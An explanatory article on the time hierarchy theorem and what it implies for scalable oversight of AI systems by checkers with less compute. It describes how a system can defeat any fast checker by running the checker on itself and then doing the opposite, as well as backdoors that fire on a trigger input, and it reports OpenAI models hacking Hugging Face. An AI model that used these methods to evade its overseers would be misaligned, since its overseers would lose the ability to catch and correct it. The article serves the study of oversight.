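# Can an overseer with less compute verify an AI system? The time hierarchy theorem and the limits of bounded checking

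## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a computer with enough extra time can answer some yes-or-no questions that no program limited to the shorter time answers correctly in every case. This is the time hierarchy theorem, one of the field's founding results. It matters to AI safety because people increasingly have to judge AI systems that do far more computing than the people judging them can. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI, and Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as the problem of supervising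 an AI system that may be better than its human supervisors at most of what a task requires.

Suppose a delivery company runs an AI route planner overnight. The planner works for six hours on a list of forty stops, including the depot, and prints a round trip of 176 kilometres. The dispatcher who has to approve it arrives ten minutes before the van leaves. She is the overseer, the one who must judge the system within a limited budget. An overseer could also be a program, or a person using one. The dispatcher cannot repeat six hours of computing in ten minutes. Whether ten minutes is enough depends largely on what she needs to know.

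### Why overseers usually have less compute

Overseers use less compute than the systems they check partly because redoing all of a system's work would double the bill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Investigating a single incident can cost far more. Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) reported that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, relied on an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits to investigate how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The researchers warned that this reliance could weaken the investigation.

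Human hours are even scarcer. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the pool of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer than comparable changes to get from first human review to acceptance. The company did not later undo a larger share of its changes, so this is no evidence of a collapse in quality, though reversals are a crude measure and miss many defects.

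The squeeze can occur without a long computation. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes staff who can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and then send it to an expert for a "sanity check", which makes the expert the bottleneck. Giving the expert an AI assistant may help, but not reliably. *READY or Not* (2026), which treats supervision as a cost to be budgeted, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

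*OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* (Puri, 2026) describes a case at the far end. The 10,000 agents took 88 hours to reach an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran throughout, they did 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century of running non-stop. Mathematicians had not yet checked the result when Puri wrote in September 2026.

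### Steps, growth rates and worst cases

Complexity theorists measure time in steps on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing devised in the 1930s, because the hours a computation takes depend on the computer's speed. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, present the machine as a formal version of a person who follows fixed rules with a scratch pad. It has one or more tapes, each a line of cells holding one symbol apiece, and each tape has a head that reads one cell at a time. A register holds the machine's current state, which is one of finitely many. In one step, the machine reads the symbols under its heads, looks up those symbols and its current state in a fixed table, then writes new symbols, changes state and moves each head by at most one cell, as the table specifies.

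The input is a string of n symbols. A time bound is a function T(n) that gives the largest number of steps a machine may take on any input of length n. For example, a machine can decide whether a string reads the same in both directions in about 3n steps. It copies the string to a second tape (n steps), runs one head back to the start (n steps), and then compares the two tapes while the heads move in opposite directions (n steps). An overseer with fewer than n steps could not read the whole input.

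The exact number of steps depends on the machine's design. With only one tape, the same task takes on the order of n^2 steps. But any reasonable design can simulate any other by running the other machine's program step by step from a description. The slowdown is at most polynomial, which means the new running time is at most some fixed power of the old. Theorists therefore care mostly about how fast a time bound grows. They write f(n) = O(g(n)) when some constant c makes f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for all large enough n. For example, 100n^2 + 24n is O(n^2).

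| Input length n | n^2 steps | 2^n steps | Time for 2^n steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | about 1.1 billion | one second |
| 60 | 3,600 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that can be asked about any input string. The route planner's task has a well-known decision version, the travelling salesman problem: given a list of cities, the distances between them and a maximum length b, is there a round trip of length at most b that visits each city exactly once? A program decides the problem only if it answers correctly on every input, so a program that fails on one list in a trillion does not meet this worst-case standard. The standard is useful when the system being checked might be untrustworthy, because its errors may fall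 on exactly the inputs that the checker handles badly.

A problem's difficulty depends on how fast the best possible program can solve it, even if nobody has thought of that program yet. For example, one way to find the shortest route through twenty cities is to try every order. There are up to 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, orders, so this would take far too long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes a method from 1962 that stores and reuses the best partial routes. It needs only about 2^n·n^2 steps for n cities, or some 420 million for twenty. So if a system takes six hours to answer a question, a faster program may still exist.

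Theorists sort decision problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and four classes matter for oversight. P contains the problems that some program decides in polynomial time, meaning within n^k steps for some fixed k. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is extra information of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. For the travelling salesman problem, the route can serve as the certificate. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains the problems that a program can decide within 2^(n^k) steps for some fixed k, such as whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board.

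Each class contains the one before it. The time hierarchy theorem implies that P is strictly smaller than EXP, so at least one of the three steps from P up to EXP must lead to a strictly larger class, but the theorem does not show which. Whether P equals NP is still open. In November 2026 Anthropic and then, later the same day, OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue, the VP≠VNP conjecture, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a "warmup" for P versus NP. Older remarks about how slow NP problems must be should now be read with some care. Many theorists used to believe that the hardest of these problems take time exponential in the size of the input, but the best-known form of that belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has been refuted, as the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) covered in October.

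### Three meanings of "verify"

The dispatcher might say that she wants to "verify" the planner and mean any of three jobs, which differ enormously in cost.

A *run check* tests whether the output is what the stated program computes on the given input. If the supplier has promised to use a particular published program, the dispatcher wants to know that the 176-kilometre route came from running that program on tonight's orders, and that nobody cut the run short or edited the sheet afterwards. The obvious method is to run the program again, which takes six hours. A run check does not test whether the program is any good, so it would pass a faithful run of a bad planner and reject a better route that the night clerk drew by hand.

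An *answer check* establishes that a particular output is correct, or at least acceptable, for a particular input. The amount of work depends on the claim. If the company needs a round trip of at most 180 kilometres, the dispatcher can tick off the forty stops, add up the forty distances and finish before the van leaves. If the company wants the shortest route, the printout helps her much less, because it has no information about the alternatives. "Acceptable" can also cover things that nobody has written down as a rule, such as whether a driver would find the schedule reasonable, which somebody has to judge. The mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes case also need an answer check, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how the agents found it.

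A *property check* establishes that the system has some property on every input it could receive. For example, the company may want to be sure that the planner never routes a van over a certain weak bridge, whatever the orders. If it serves 1,000 addresses, there are more than 10^70 possible lists of forty stops, so a thousand nights without a violation would test almost none of them. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also discusses backdoors, which are deliberate changes that make a system behave differently on a particular "trigger" input and might be impossible to detect until that input arrives. A planner with a backdoor could route a van over the bridge for one particular list of stops and avoid it for all others.

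A property check and a run check can together replace an answer check. If the planner finds the shortest route on every list, and this sheet came from the planner, the route on the sheet is the shortest. The inference doesn't work in reverse, because one correct route is evidence about only one list.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker takes a claim and either passes it or rejects it. It is sound if it never passes a false claim, and complete if it never rejects a true one. Checkers that make random choices usually meet a weaker standard, which allows each kind of error with small probability. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects every claim is sound and one that passes every claim is complete.

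Suppose the dispatcher wants to check that the printed route is the shortest, and each road is equally long in both directions. Any round trip uses two roads at each stop, so adding up the two shortest roads at every stop and halving the total gives a lower bound on its length. She could pass the route only if its length equals that bound. This check is fast and sound, but it is not complete, because on most maps even the shortest route is longer than the bound. Or she could try swapping each pair of stops, 780 swaps in all, and pass the route if no swap makes it shorter. This check is fast and complete, because no swap can shorten the shortest route, but it is not sound, because some longer routes can't be shortened by a swap either. Comparing the route with all the others would be both sound and complete, but it would take far longer than ten minutes, and the difficulty is to get both properties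 within that budget.

### The question

Given an input x of length n, the system returns an output y within T(n) steps. The overseer has a time bound of t(n) steps, where T grows faster than t. Is there a checker that runs within t(n) steps and is both sound and complete for every input?

The question must state the claim to be checked. In a run check, the claim is "this program returns y on x", and in an answer check it is "y is a correct answer to x". In a property check, it is "this program has the property on every x". For a property check, the checker's input is the program, and n is the length of the program's text.

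An overseer working alone has only the input, the output, the system's program and her t(n) steps. She may also have help from a party that has much more compute but that she has no reason to trust, possibly the system itself. Complexity theorists call the helper a prover and the party that tests its arguments a verifier. UK AISI frames scalable oversight in these terms, asking whether a trusted verifier with bounded computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a stronger, untrusted prover. For each kind of check, the question is whether an overseer limited to t(n) steps can do it alone and, if she can't, what kind of untrusted help would make it possible.

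## The time hierarchy theorem and how it is proved

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some programs that take n^3 steps have no equivalent that gives the same answers in n^2 steps. An overseer limited to n^2 steps therefore can't always reproduce a program's answers by running a faster version of it.

### The statement

Let T be a time-constructible function, a condition explained below. Then there is a decision problem that some multitape Turing machine solves in O(T(n)) steps but that no multitape Turing machine solves in o(T(n)/log T(n)) steps.

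The notation f(n) = o(g(n)) means that f(n) grows more slowly than g(n), so that the ratio f(n)/g(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For example, n^2 is o(n^3), but n^2/100 is not o(n^2), because the ratio stays at one hundredth. The logarithm is to base 2, so log T(n) is the number of times one must halve T(n) to reach 1. If T(n) = n^3, then log T(n) = 3 log n, and no machine solves the problem within a time bound that grows more slowly than n^3/log n.

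Textbooks often give an equivalent version in terms of classes. DTIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that deterministic machines solve in O(t(n)) steps. A machine is deterministic if its table always allows exactly one next step. *Diagonalization*, a draft chapter of Arora and Barak's textbook (2006), states that if t(n)·log t(n) = o(T(n)), then DTIME(t(n)) is strictly smaller than DTIME(T(n)).

A function T is time-constructible if some machine, given an input of length n, can compute T(n) in O(T(n)) steps. The usual bounds, such as n log n, n^2 and 2^n, qualify. The proof needs this condition because it builds a machine that has to stop itself after T(n) steps, which the machine could not do if working out when to stop took longer than that.

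The theorem is false without the condition that T be time-constructible. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved the gap theorem, which says that for some computable T, machines with 2^T(n) steps solve exactly the same problems as machines with T(n) steps. The first n machines have only finitely many running times on inputs of length n, so there is a number k such that none of those times falls between k and 2^k. T(n) is defined to be that k. Any machine that always halts within 2^T(n) steps therefore halts within T(n) steps, except perhaps on some short inputs. Functions like this are artificial, and nobody would choose one as a compute budget.

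### The proof

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to prove that no list can contain every real number. Here, the proof constructs a machine that, for each machine on a list, gives the opposite answer on one particular input.

The list comes from writing machines as strings. A machine's table is finite, so we can write it in 0s and 1s. We treat any string that isn't a valid description as describing a machine that immediately answers "no", so every string x describes some machine, M_x. We can also pad a description with meaningless symbols, as a programmer might add blank lines to code. Every machine therefore has infinitely many descriptions, including arbitrarily long ones.

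A single universal machine can read the description of any machine and simulate it. Simulating s steps takes at most C·s·log s steps, where C depends on how many tapes, states and symbols the simulated machine has, but not on the input.

Now define a machine D, which does the following on an input x of length n:

1. Work out T(n) and set a clock to that many steps.
2. Simulate M_x on the input x, its own description, until it answers or the clock runs out.
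3. If M_x answered, give the opposite answer. If the clock ran out, answer "no".

D always stops within O(T(n)) steps, so it solves some decision problem within that bound. The table below compares D's answers with those of the listed machines, using 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". String x1 describes machine 1, x2 describes machine 2, and so on.

| Machine | Input x1 | Input x2 | Input x3 | Input x4 |
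|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| M3 | 0 | 0 | **clock ran out** | 1 |
| M4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

D differs from M1 on x1, from M2 on x2 and from M4 on x4. It may agree with M3 on x3, because the simulation did not finish. Padding makes M3 appear again further down the list under longer descriptions, and if M3 is fast, the simulation finishes on a long enough one.

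Suppose a machine M gives the same answer as D on every input and takes only t(n) steps, where t(n) = o(T(n)/log T(n)). Simulating M takes at most C·t(n)·log t(n) steps for some constant C. This grows more slowly than T(n), so it is less than T(n) once n is large enough, however large C is. Let x be a description of M that is at least that long. On input x, D finishes simulating M and gives the opposite answer. This contradicts the assumption that M agrees with D on every input, so no such M exists.

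D also has a description, so it is on its own list. When D receives that description as input, it starts to simulate itself, runs out of time and answers "no", so it never has to give the opposite of its own answer. Without the clock, it would have to, and the same contradiction shows that no program can decide in general whether other programs halt.

### An example: n^2 against n^3

Take T(n) = n^3 and suppose that M runs in 5n^2 steps. Suppose also that its shortest description has 1,000 symbols and that C is 1,000. (These figures are made up, but nothing depends on them.)

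On the shortest description, M takes 5 million steps. Simulating them could take 1,000 × 5 million × 22, or about 110 billion steps, while D's clock allows only 1,000^3, or one billion. D might run out of time, answer "no" and happen to agree with M. If the description is padded to 200,000 symbols, M takes 200 billion steps. Simulating them takes at most about 7.5 × 10^15 steps, and the clock allows 8 × 10^15. D therefore finishes and gives the opposite answer to M, as it does on every longer description of M.

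A larger C would only require more padding. The same argument separates n^2 from n^2.01, and from n^2·(log n)^2. It does not directly separate n^2 from n^2·log n, because simulating n^2 steps takes on the order of n^2·log n steps, and the constant C could make the simulation exceed the time limit on every input.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Hartmanis and Stearns worked at the General Electric Research Laboratory in Schenectady, New York. Their main breakthroughs began in November 1962, according to the blog *Computational Complexity* (2015). The journal received their paper in April 1963 and published it in May 1965.

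The original theorem differs slightly from the modern one. In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) mostly studied how fast a machine can print the digits of an infinite binary sequence, and treated yes-or-no questions about strings as a generalisation. They also needed a much wider gap between the smaller time bound t(n) and the larger one T(n), because t(n)^2 had to be negligible next to T(n). If the smaller bound was n^2, a larger bound of n^3 was not enough, and it had to grow faster than n^4.

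The square came from the simulation. A universal machine has a fixed number of tapes but has to simulate machines with any number of them, so Hartmanis and Stearns stored all the simulated tapes on one tape, with the cells under the simulated heads side by side. To simulate one step, the machine swept across everything written so far and shifted the contents into place. After s steps the written part can be about s cells long, so s sweeps take on the order of s^2 steps. The first open problem in their paper was to close this gap, and they were "inclined to believe" that any difference in growth rate would be enough.

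A year later, Hennie and Stearns (1966), in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, cut the cost from s^2 to s·log s. Their simulating machine keeps the symbol under each simulated head in a fixed "home" column and moves the tape's contents past it. Moving everything at every step would again cost about s^2, so they left slack. On each side of the home column, they marked off blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on cells, with two levels in each block, so that a block can hold up to twice its normal load or stand empty. Most steps disturb only the smallest blocks. Now and then the machine has to tidy the first i blocks on each side, and two facts about this tidying give the bound:

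- Tidying the first i blocks takes at most β·2^i steps, for some constant β.
- In s simulated steps, the machine does this at most s/2^(i−2) times.

Multiplying these gives at most 4βs steps for each value of i. The bound is the same for every i because bigger clean-ups take more steps but are proportionally rarer. There are about log s + 2 values of i, so the total for each simulated tape is at most 4βs(log s + 2) steps, which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from.

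A faster simulation would give a sharper theorem, and *Notes on Complexity Theory* identifies the logarithmic overhead as the barrier. In 1982, Martin Fürer removed this overhead for machines that all have the same fixed number of tapes, two or more, because such machines can simulate one another with only a constant-factor slowdown. When the number of tapes can vary, the 1966 result is still the tightest known, according to the blog's obituary *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)*.

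### Constant factors and random-access machines

For time bounds comfortably above n, multitape Turing machines can solve the same problems in T(n) steps as in 2T(n) steps, so no theorem can separate the two. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that such a machine can always be sped up by a constant factor. The faster machine packs two neighbouring cells into one, using a larger set of symbols, and does two of the old steps in each new one. This amounts to using better hardware, which the model doesn't count as extra time.

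A random-access machine is closer to a real computer. It has a fixed set of instructions and can fetch any memory cell directly, without moving a head along a tape. One such machine can simulate another and count its steps with only a constant-factor slowdown, so the theorem for these machines has no logarithmic factor. For every time-constructible f, there is a constant a such that some problem is solvable in a·f(n) steps but not in f(n) steps. Ivan Sudborough and A. Zalcberg published results of this kind in 1976, and Neil Jones proved one in 1993 for a simple programming language. In 2003, Amir Ben-Amram showed that for polynomial bounds that grow faster than n, a can be arbitrarily close to 1, so even 1% more time is enough to solve a new problem.

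### Nondeterministic machines

A nondeterministic machine is a theoretical computer that may have several allowed next steps, and it accepts an input if at least one sequence of choices ends in "yes". It can guess a certificate and then check it, so the problems these machines solve in polynomial time are exactly those in NP.

The proof above fails at step 3 for nondeterministic machines. Such a machine answers "yes" if at least one sequence of choices accepts, and "no" only if every sequence fails. There can be exponentially many sequences, so D has no obvious way to give the opposite answer in time.

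Stephen Cook overcame this obstacle in 1972. Joel Seiferas, Michael Fischer and Albert Meyer sharpened the result in 1978, and Stanislav Žák gave a much simpler proof in 1983. The theorem is that if t(n+1) = o(T(n)), then nondeterministic machines can solve strictly more problems in O(T(n)) steps than in O(t(n)) steps. The condition has no logarithmic factor because nondeterministic machines can simulate one another with a constant-factor slowdown.

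Žák's technique, which Arora and Barak call lazy diagonalisation, delays the contradiction. It assigns each machine M its own block of input lengths, from a up to some b that is exponentially larger than a, and uses only inputs made up entirely of 1s. At every length in the block except the last, D copies the answer that M gives at the next length up, which it can do easily by making the same guesses as M. At length b, D gives the opposite of M's answer at length a. D has time to try every sequence of choices M could make at length a, because a is so much smaller than b.

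If M agreed with D throughout the block, M's answer at length a would equal its answer at length a+1, and so on up to length b. But M's answer at b would also be the opposite of its answer at a, which is a contradiction. So M and D disagree somewhere in the block, although the proof does not show where.

### Machines that toss coins

Nobody has proved the time hierarchy theorem for machines that toss coins, though it would be useful because checkers often rely on random tests. BPTIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that some coin-tossing machine solves in O(t(n)) steps, answering each input correctly with probability at least 2/3.

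A list of all coin-tossing machines includes some that break the 2/3 rule, and these cause a problem for D. A machine might output "yes" half the time on its own description. If D simulates it and gives the opposite answer, D also outputs "yes" half the time and so breaks the rule. Removing these machines from the list would require deciding whether a machine obeys the rule on every input, which no program can do in general.

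Only a weak hierarchy theorem for coin-tossing machines can be proved directly. A deterministic machine can simulate t coin-tossing steps in roughly 2^t steps by trying every sequence of tosses, so the ordinary theorem separates time t from time about 2^t. As of Fortnow and Santhanam's *Hierarchy Theorems for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2004), nobody had been able to prove even that coin-tossing machines can do more in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial, than in linear time.

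They could prove much more by allowing one bit of advice, which is information that the machine doesn't have to compute and that depends only on the length of the input. With one bit each, machines with n^b steps solve strictly more problems than machines with n^a steps, whenever 1 ≤ a < b. The proof builds on work by Boaz Barak, who had needed about log log n bits. Barak took a very hard problem for which a fast randomised test can catch wrong answers, instead of running down a list of machines and giving opposite answers. He then built a program that tries all other programs on the problem and returns an answer that passes the test. This program is at most polynomially slower than the best one possible, so its running time marks roughly where the problem becomes solvable. Padding the inputs lowers that threshold to polynomial time. Nobody knows how to compute the running time efficiently,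 so the advice supplies the missing information. Van Melkebeek and Pervyshev (2005), in *A Generic Time Hierarchy for Semantic Models With One Bit of Advice*, extended the result to every reasonable kind of machine that has to obey a rule of this sort.

The one bit of advice hides the original difficulty, because the machine may break the 2/3 rule whenever it gets the wrong bit. Fortnow and Santhanam point out that if their theorem held under a stricter definition that forbids this, the version without advice would follow immediately.

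Another way to relax the question is to require correct answers on only some inputs. A promise problem has a set of "yes" inputs and a set of "no" inputs, and the machine may do anything on all other inputs. Many researchers assumed that the hierarchy theorem for promise problems was easy to prove, and the theorist Oded Goldreich admits that he shared this "false belief". In the usual proof, D gives the opposite answer to M when the input is M's description. But that description might be in neither set, and then the disagreement doesn't show that M fails to solve the problem.

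*A note on a hierarchy theorem for promise-BPTIME* (Songhua He, 2025) repairs the argument with Žák's blocks. If M has a clear answer at every length in its block, the earlier contradiction applies unchanged. Otherwise, there is a longest input in the block on which M has no clear answer. The new problem does have an answer on that input, because it copies M's clear answer at the next length up or, at the end of the block, because the construction fixes an answer. M therefore fails on an input where the problem requires an answer. This gives a hierarchy for promise problems with almost the same logarithmic gap as the deterministic theorem.

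The plain version was still open when He revised the note in December 2025, and it appears to be open now. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, as *Computational Complexity* reported in *Open No More* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the theory papers in the release, lists nothing on a hierarchy for probabilistic time. One of the manuscripts proves that coin tosses add nothing to the power of machines with a logarithmic amount of memory, but that result concerns memory. The doubt is mostly about how to prove the theorem rather than whether it is true, since plausible assumptions about other hard problems already imply versions of it.

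### What follows for P, NP and EXP

The deterministic theorem separates P from EXP. Every polynomial grows more slowly than 2^n, so DTIME(2^n) contains all of P. Since 2^n·log(2^n) = n·2^n, which is o(4^n), the theorem implies that DTIME(4^n) contains a problem that DTIME(2^n) does not. That problem is in EXP but not in P.

The problem that D solves is contrived, but the theorem also implies that some more natural problems have no polynomial-time solution. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed how to translate any problem in EXP, in polynomial time, into a question about n-by-n chess. If a polynomial-time program could answer those questions, P would equal EXP. The theorem proves that P and EXP differ, so no such program exists, and this does not depend on any unproved conjecture. The theorem also shows that no fixed exponent is enough for every problem in P. For example,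 some problems can be solved in n^5000 steps but not in n^4999.

The theorem does not settle whether P equals NP, because it compares machines with different amounts of the same resource, whereas P and NP differ in the kind of machine. Connecting the two requires knowing how much deterministic time it takes to replace guessing. Trying every guess turns t steps into about 2^O(t), which puts NP inside EXP but does not show where in EXP it lies. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 improved this bound slightly. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (*Computational Complexity*, 2026) gives an exponent smaller than t by a factor of roughly √(log t), ignoring some smaller terms, which is still far from a polynomial bound.

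There is also reason to think that diagonalisation alone will never settle whether P equals NP. Arora and Barak point out that the proof relies only on the facts that strings can describe machines and that machines can simulate one another with little overhead. Both facts remain true if every machine can consult the same oracle, a black box that answers any question of some fixed kind in one step. Theorists say that such a proof relativises. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. The first is so powerful that guessing adds nothing. The second may or may not contain a string of each length n. A deterministic machine would have to search through up to 2^n candidates to find out, while a nondeterministic one can guess. An argument that relativises would have to reach the same conclusion with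 both oracles, so it can't settle the question.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 *Computational Complexity* post, advises readers who expect AI to settle P versus NP soon, "don't hold your breath". Unlike any proof that would settle P versus NP, the proof of the hierarchy theorem relativises. This means that when two machines share a black box of any kind, the one with enough extra time can still solve problems that the other cannot.

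## What the theorem implies for an overseer working alone

The time hierarchy theorem is about solving problems, and it also limits checkers because checking a program is itself a problem to solve. Suppose the dispatcher wants to know whether tonight's run of the route planner will send a van over the weak bridge. In general terms, she is asking whether system M, on input x, produces the forbidden output within T steps.

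An overseer working alone can always run M on x for T steps and watch what it does. No other method that works for every M and every x is much faster. This follows from applying the diagonal proof of the time hierarchy theorem to the overseer.

### A system that runs its own overseer

Suppose that a program V answers the overseer's question correctly for every M and x, in at most t steps. A programmer who has a copy of V can then write a system D, which does the following on an input x:

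1. Write out the question "does the program that x describes, on input x, produce the forbidden output within T steps?"
2. Run V on that question.
3. If V answers "no", produce the forbidden output. If V answers "yes", print something harmless and stop.

When D receives its own description as input, the question in step 1 is about D itself. If V answers "yes", D never produces the forbidden output, so V is wrong. If V answers "no", D produces the forbidden output, and V is wrong again provided that D does so within T steps.

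Step 1 takes time proportional to n, the length of D's description. Step 2 takes time on the order of t·log t if D simulates V from V's description. If T grows faster than both n and t·log t, the total falls below T once the programmer has padded D's description enough. V then makes a mistake, so no such V exists.

The programmer can avoid the logarithm by copying V's instructions into D, so that V runs at full speed and step 2 takes only t steps. If the dispatcher's checking program takes ten minutes, a malicious supplier could sell her a planner that spends its first ten minutes running that program on itself, which leaves it well over five hours. If the program outputs "this planner will avoid the bridge", the planner prints a route over the bridge.

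In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a version of this for a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The program that defeats a given gatekeeper consists of the gatekeeper's own code, a few fixed instructions and the number T, so it is only about log T bits long, plus a constant. A short program can therefore take very long to check, and no gatekeeper that is always right runs in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of digits in T.

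Pérez-Acle also ran the construction against eight gatekeepers, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time about the programs written to defeat them. One ran the program for half the limit, another searched its text for the forbidden operation, and another judged it by its length. These runs only illustrate the proof, but they show that the construction works as ordinary code.

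### Why re-running is close to the best possible check

This construction does not work against an overseer who re-runs the system. Suppose V simulates D for T steps. Inside that simulation, D runs V, which simulates D, and so on, and D produces no forbidden output within the T steps. V therefore correctly answers "no". D then receives this answer and produces the forbidden output, but only after more than T steps, so it doesn't count.

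On a multitape Turing machine, re-running takes at most about T·log T steps. The argument above shows that an overseer who is always right must take about T steps on some questions. The best possible check can therefore be faster than re-running by a factor of at most about log T, ignoring constants. At a billion steps a second, the planner's six hours come to about 2 × 10^13 steps, and log T is about 44. This speedup could only remove the overhead of simulation, so the dispatcher would still need roughly the planner's six hours.

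On a random-access machine, re-running has no logarithmic overhead, and the gap shrinks to a constant factor. Pérez-Acle explains this with a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs a program and blocks the forbidden operation if it comes up. In the worst case, a check that is always right takes as long as running the program in the sandbox, to within a constant factor. The dispatcher could re-run the planner in ten minutes on a computer 36 times as fast, but that would take as much compute as the planner used, and she has less.

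A similar idea in physics and computer science is called computational irreducibility. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that for most systems that evolve step by step under a fixed rule, there is no shortcut to the state after n steps. The idea is hard to define precisely. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) argues that requiring a predictor to pass through exactly the same states as the system would be too strict, because a predictor could follow a slightly different path and correct the result at the end without saving any time. For universal machines, though, the paper uses the hierarchy theorem to show that nobody can speed one up by more than logarithmic factors. A larger speedup would apply to every program the machine simulates, including programs that the theorem says have no such faster equivalent.

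The same limit applies to run checks by an overseer without help, because a run check tests whether the program outputs the reported y, just as the earlier check tests for the forbidden output. Unless t is close to T, no checker that runs in t steps is both sound and complete for every program and input.

### A system for each overseer, and one system for all of them

The argument so far supports the claim that for each fast overseer, some system defeats her. The system may be different for each overseer, since D contains a copy of V. That leaves some hope for an overseer who knows in advance which system she will face, because she could study that system for years and write a checker for it alone.

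The theorem also rules this out for some systems. One is the machine built in the theorem's proof, which simulates other machines and gives the opposite answer whenever it has time to finish. No much faster overseer can predict this system's behaviour on every input. If "yes" is the forbidden output, an overseer who could always predict whether the system will answer "yes" would solve the same problem as the system. The University of Washington's *Lecture 5* shows that no machine can do that in t steps if t·log t = o(T).

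The overseer's program appears in the input, not in this system, so the system's author doesn't need to know of the overseer who will check it. *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) gives such an input for a system that runs for exponential time. If the checker's code is a string e, the input consists of as many 1s as e has symbols, then a 0, then e, then enough further 0s to give the system time to finish simulating the checker. When the system has exponentially more time than the checker, it may not need any further 0s. Without them, a checker with 1,000 symbols of code gives an input of length 2,001. If the checker takes n^3 steps on an input of length n, it takes about 8 billion steps on this one, while the system can simulate 2^2001 steps, a number with 603 digits.

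The second claim holds however long the overseer spent preparing, which makes it stronger than the first, but it also leaves a logarithmic gap that the first does not, because a system that must cope with every overseer has to simulate them from their descriptions. Neither claim can be strengthened to give a single input that defeats every overseer. The correct answer on any one input is either "yes" or "no", and a program that always gives that answer is right about that input, even if only by luck.

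### Which errors the overseer has to make

An overseer with too little time has to make mistakes, but she can choose which kind. To check the claim "this system will not produce the forbidden output on x within T steps", she might run the system for as long as her time budget allows, pass it if the run ends harmlessly, and reject it if the run misbehaves or is still going. This check is sound because she passes only runs she has followed to the end, but it is incomplete because she also rejects every harmless run that outlasts her budget.

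The overseer could instead pass any system that has not misbehaved by the time she has to stop. This check is complete, since it never rejects a harmless system, but a harmful system can pass it by misbehaving only after she stops.

Each overseer has her own version of the system D from the first argument, which produces the forbidden output if she passes it and prints something harmless if she rejects it. A sound overseer therefore has to reject her D, which means she rejects a harmless system. A complete overseer has to pass her D, which then produces the forbidden output.

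A program based on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a less contrived example of a wrong rejection. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 up to 4 × 10^18 and produces the forbidden output if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless, because mathematicians have already checked all these numbers and found no exception. But at a billion numbers a second, the program would take about 63 years to get through all of the roughly 2 × 10^18 numbers. An overseer who followed it at that speed for a day would see about 0.004% of the run and then have to reject the program.

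Pérez-Acle uses the version of this program with no upper limit, which is harmless only if the conjecture is true. The program passed a test of up to a million steps every time. The same test caught a control program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, at step 1,001. So the test could catch errors that appeared within a million steps, but it couldn't rule out later ones.

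The overseer can reduce her wrong rejections and keep her checker sound. She could let it look up the published result on Goldbach's conjecture, or pass any program whose text never mentions the forbidden operation. Linux uses a checker of this sort, the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to the core of the operating system only if it can prove the extension safe. The share of harmless programs that a simple rule wrongly rejects depends on the kind of program. Pérez-Acle applied the rule "the forbidden operation appears nowhere" to every possible machine of a very small kind, and it passed 71.9% of the harmless machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Better rules would pass more, but any improved checker that is still fast is a new V, and there is a new D that it wrongly rejects.

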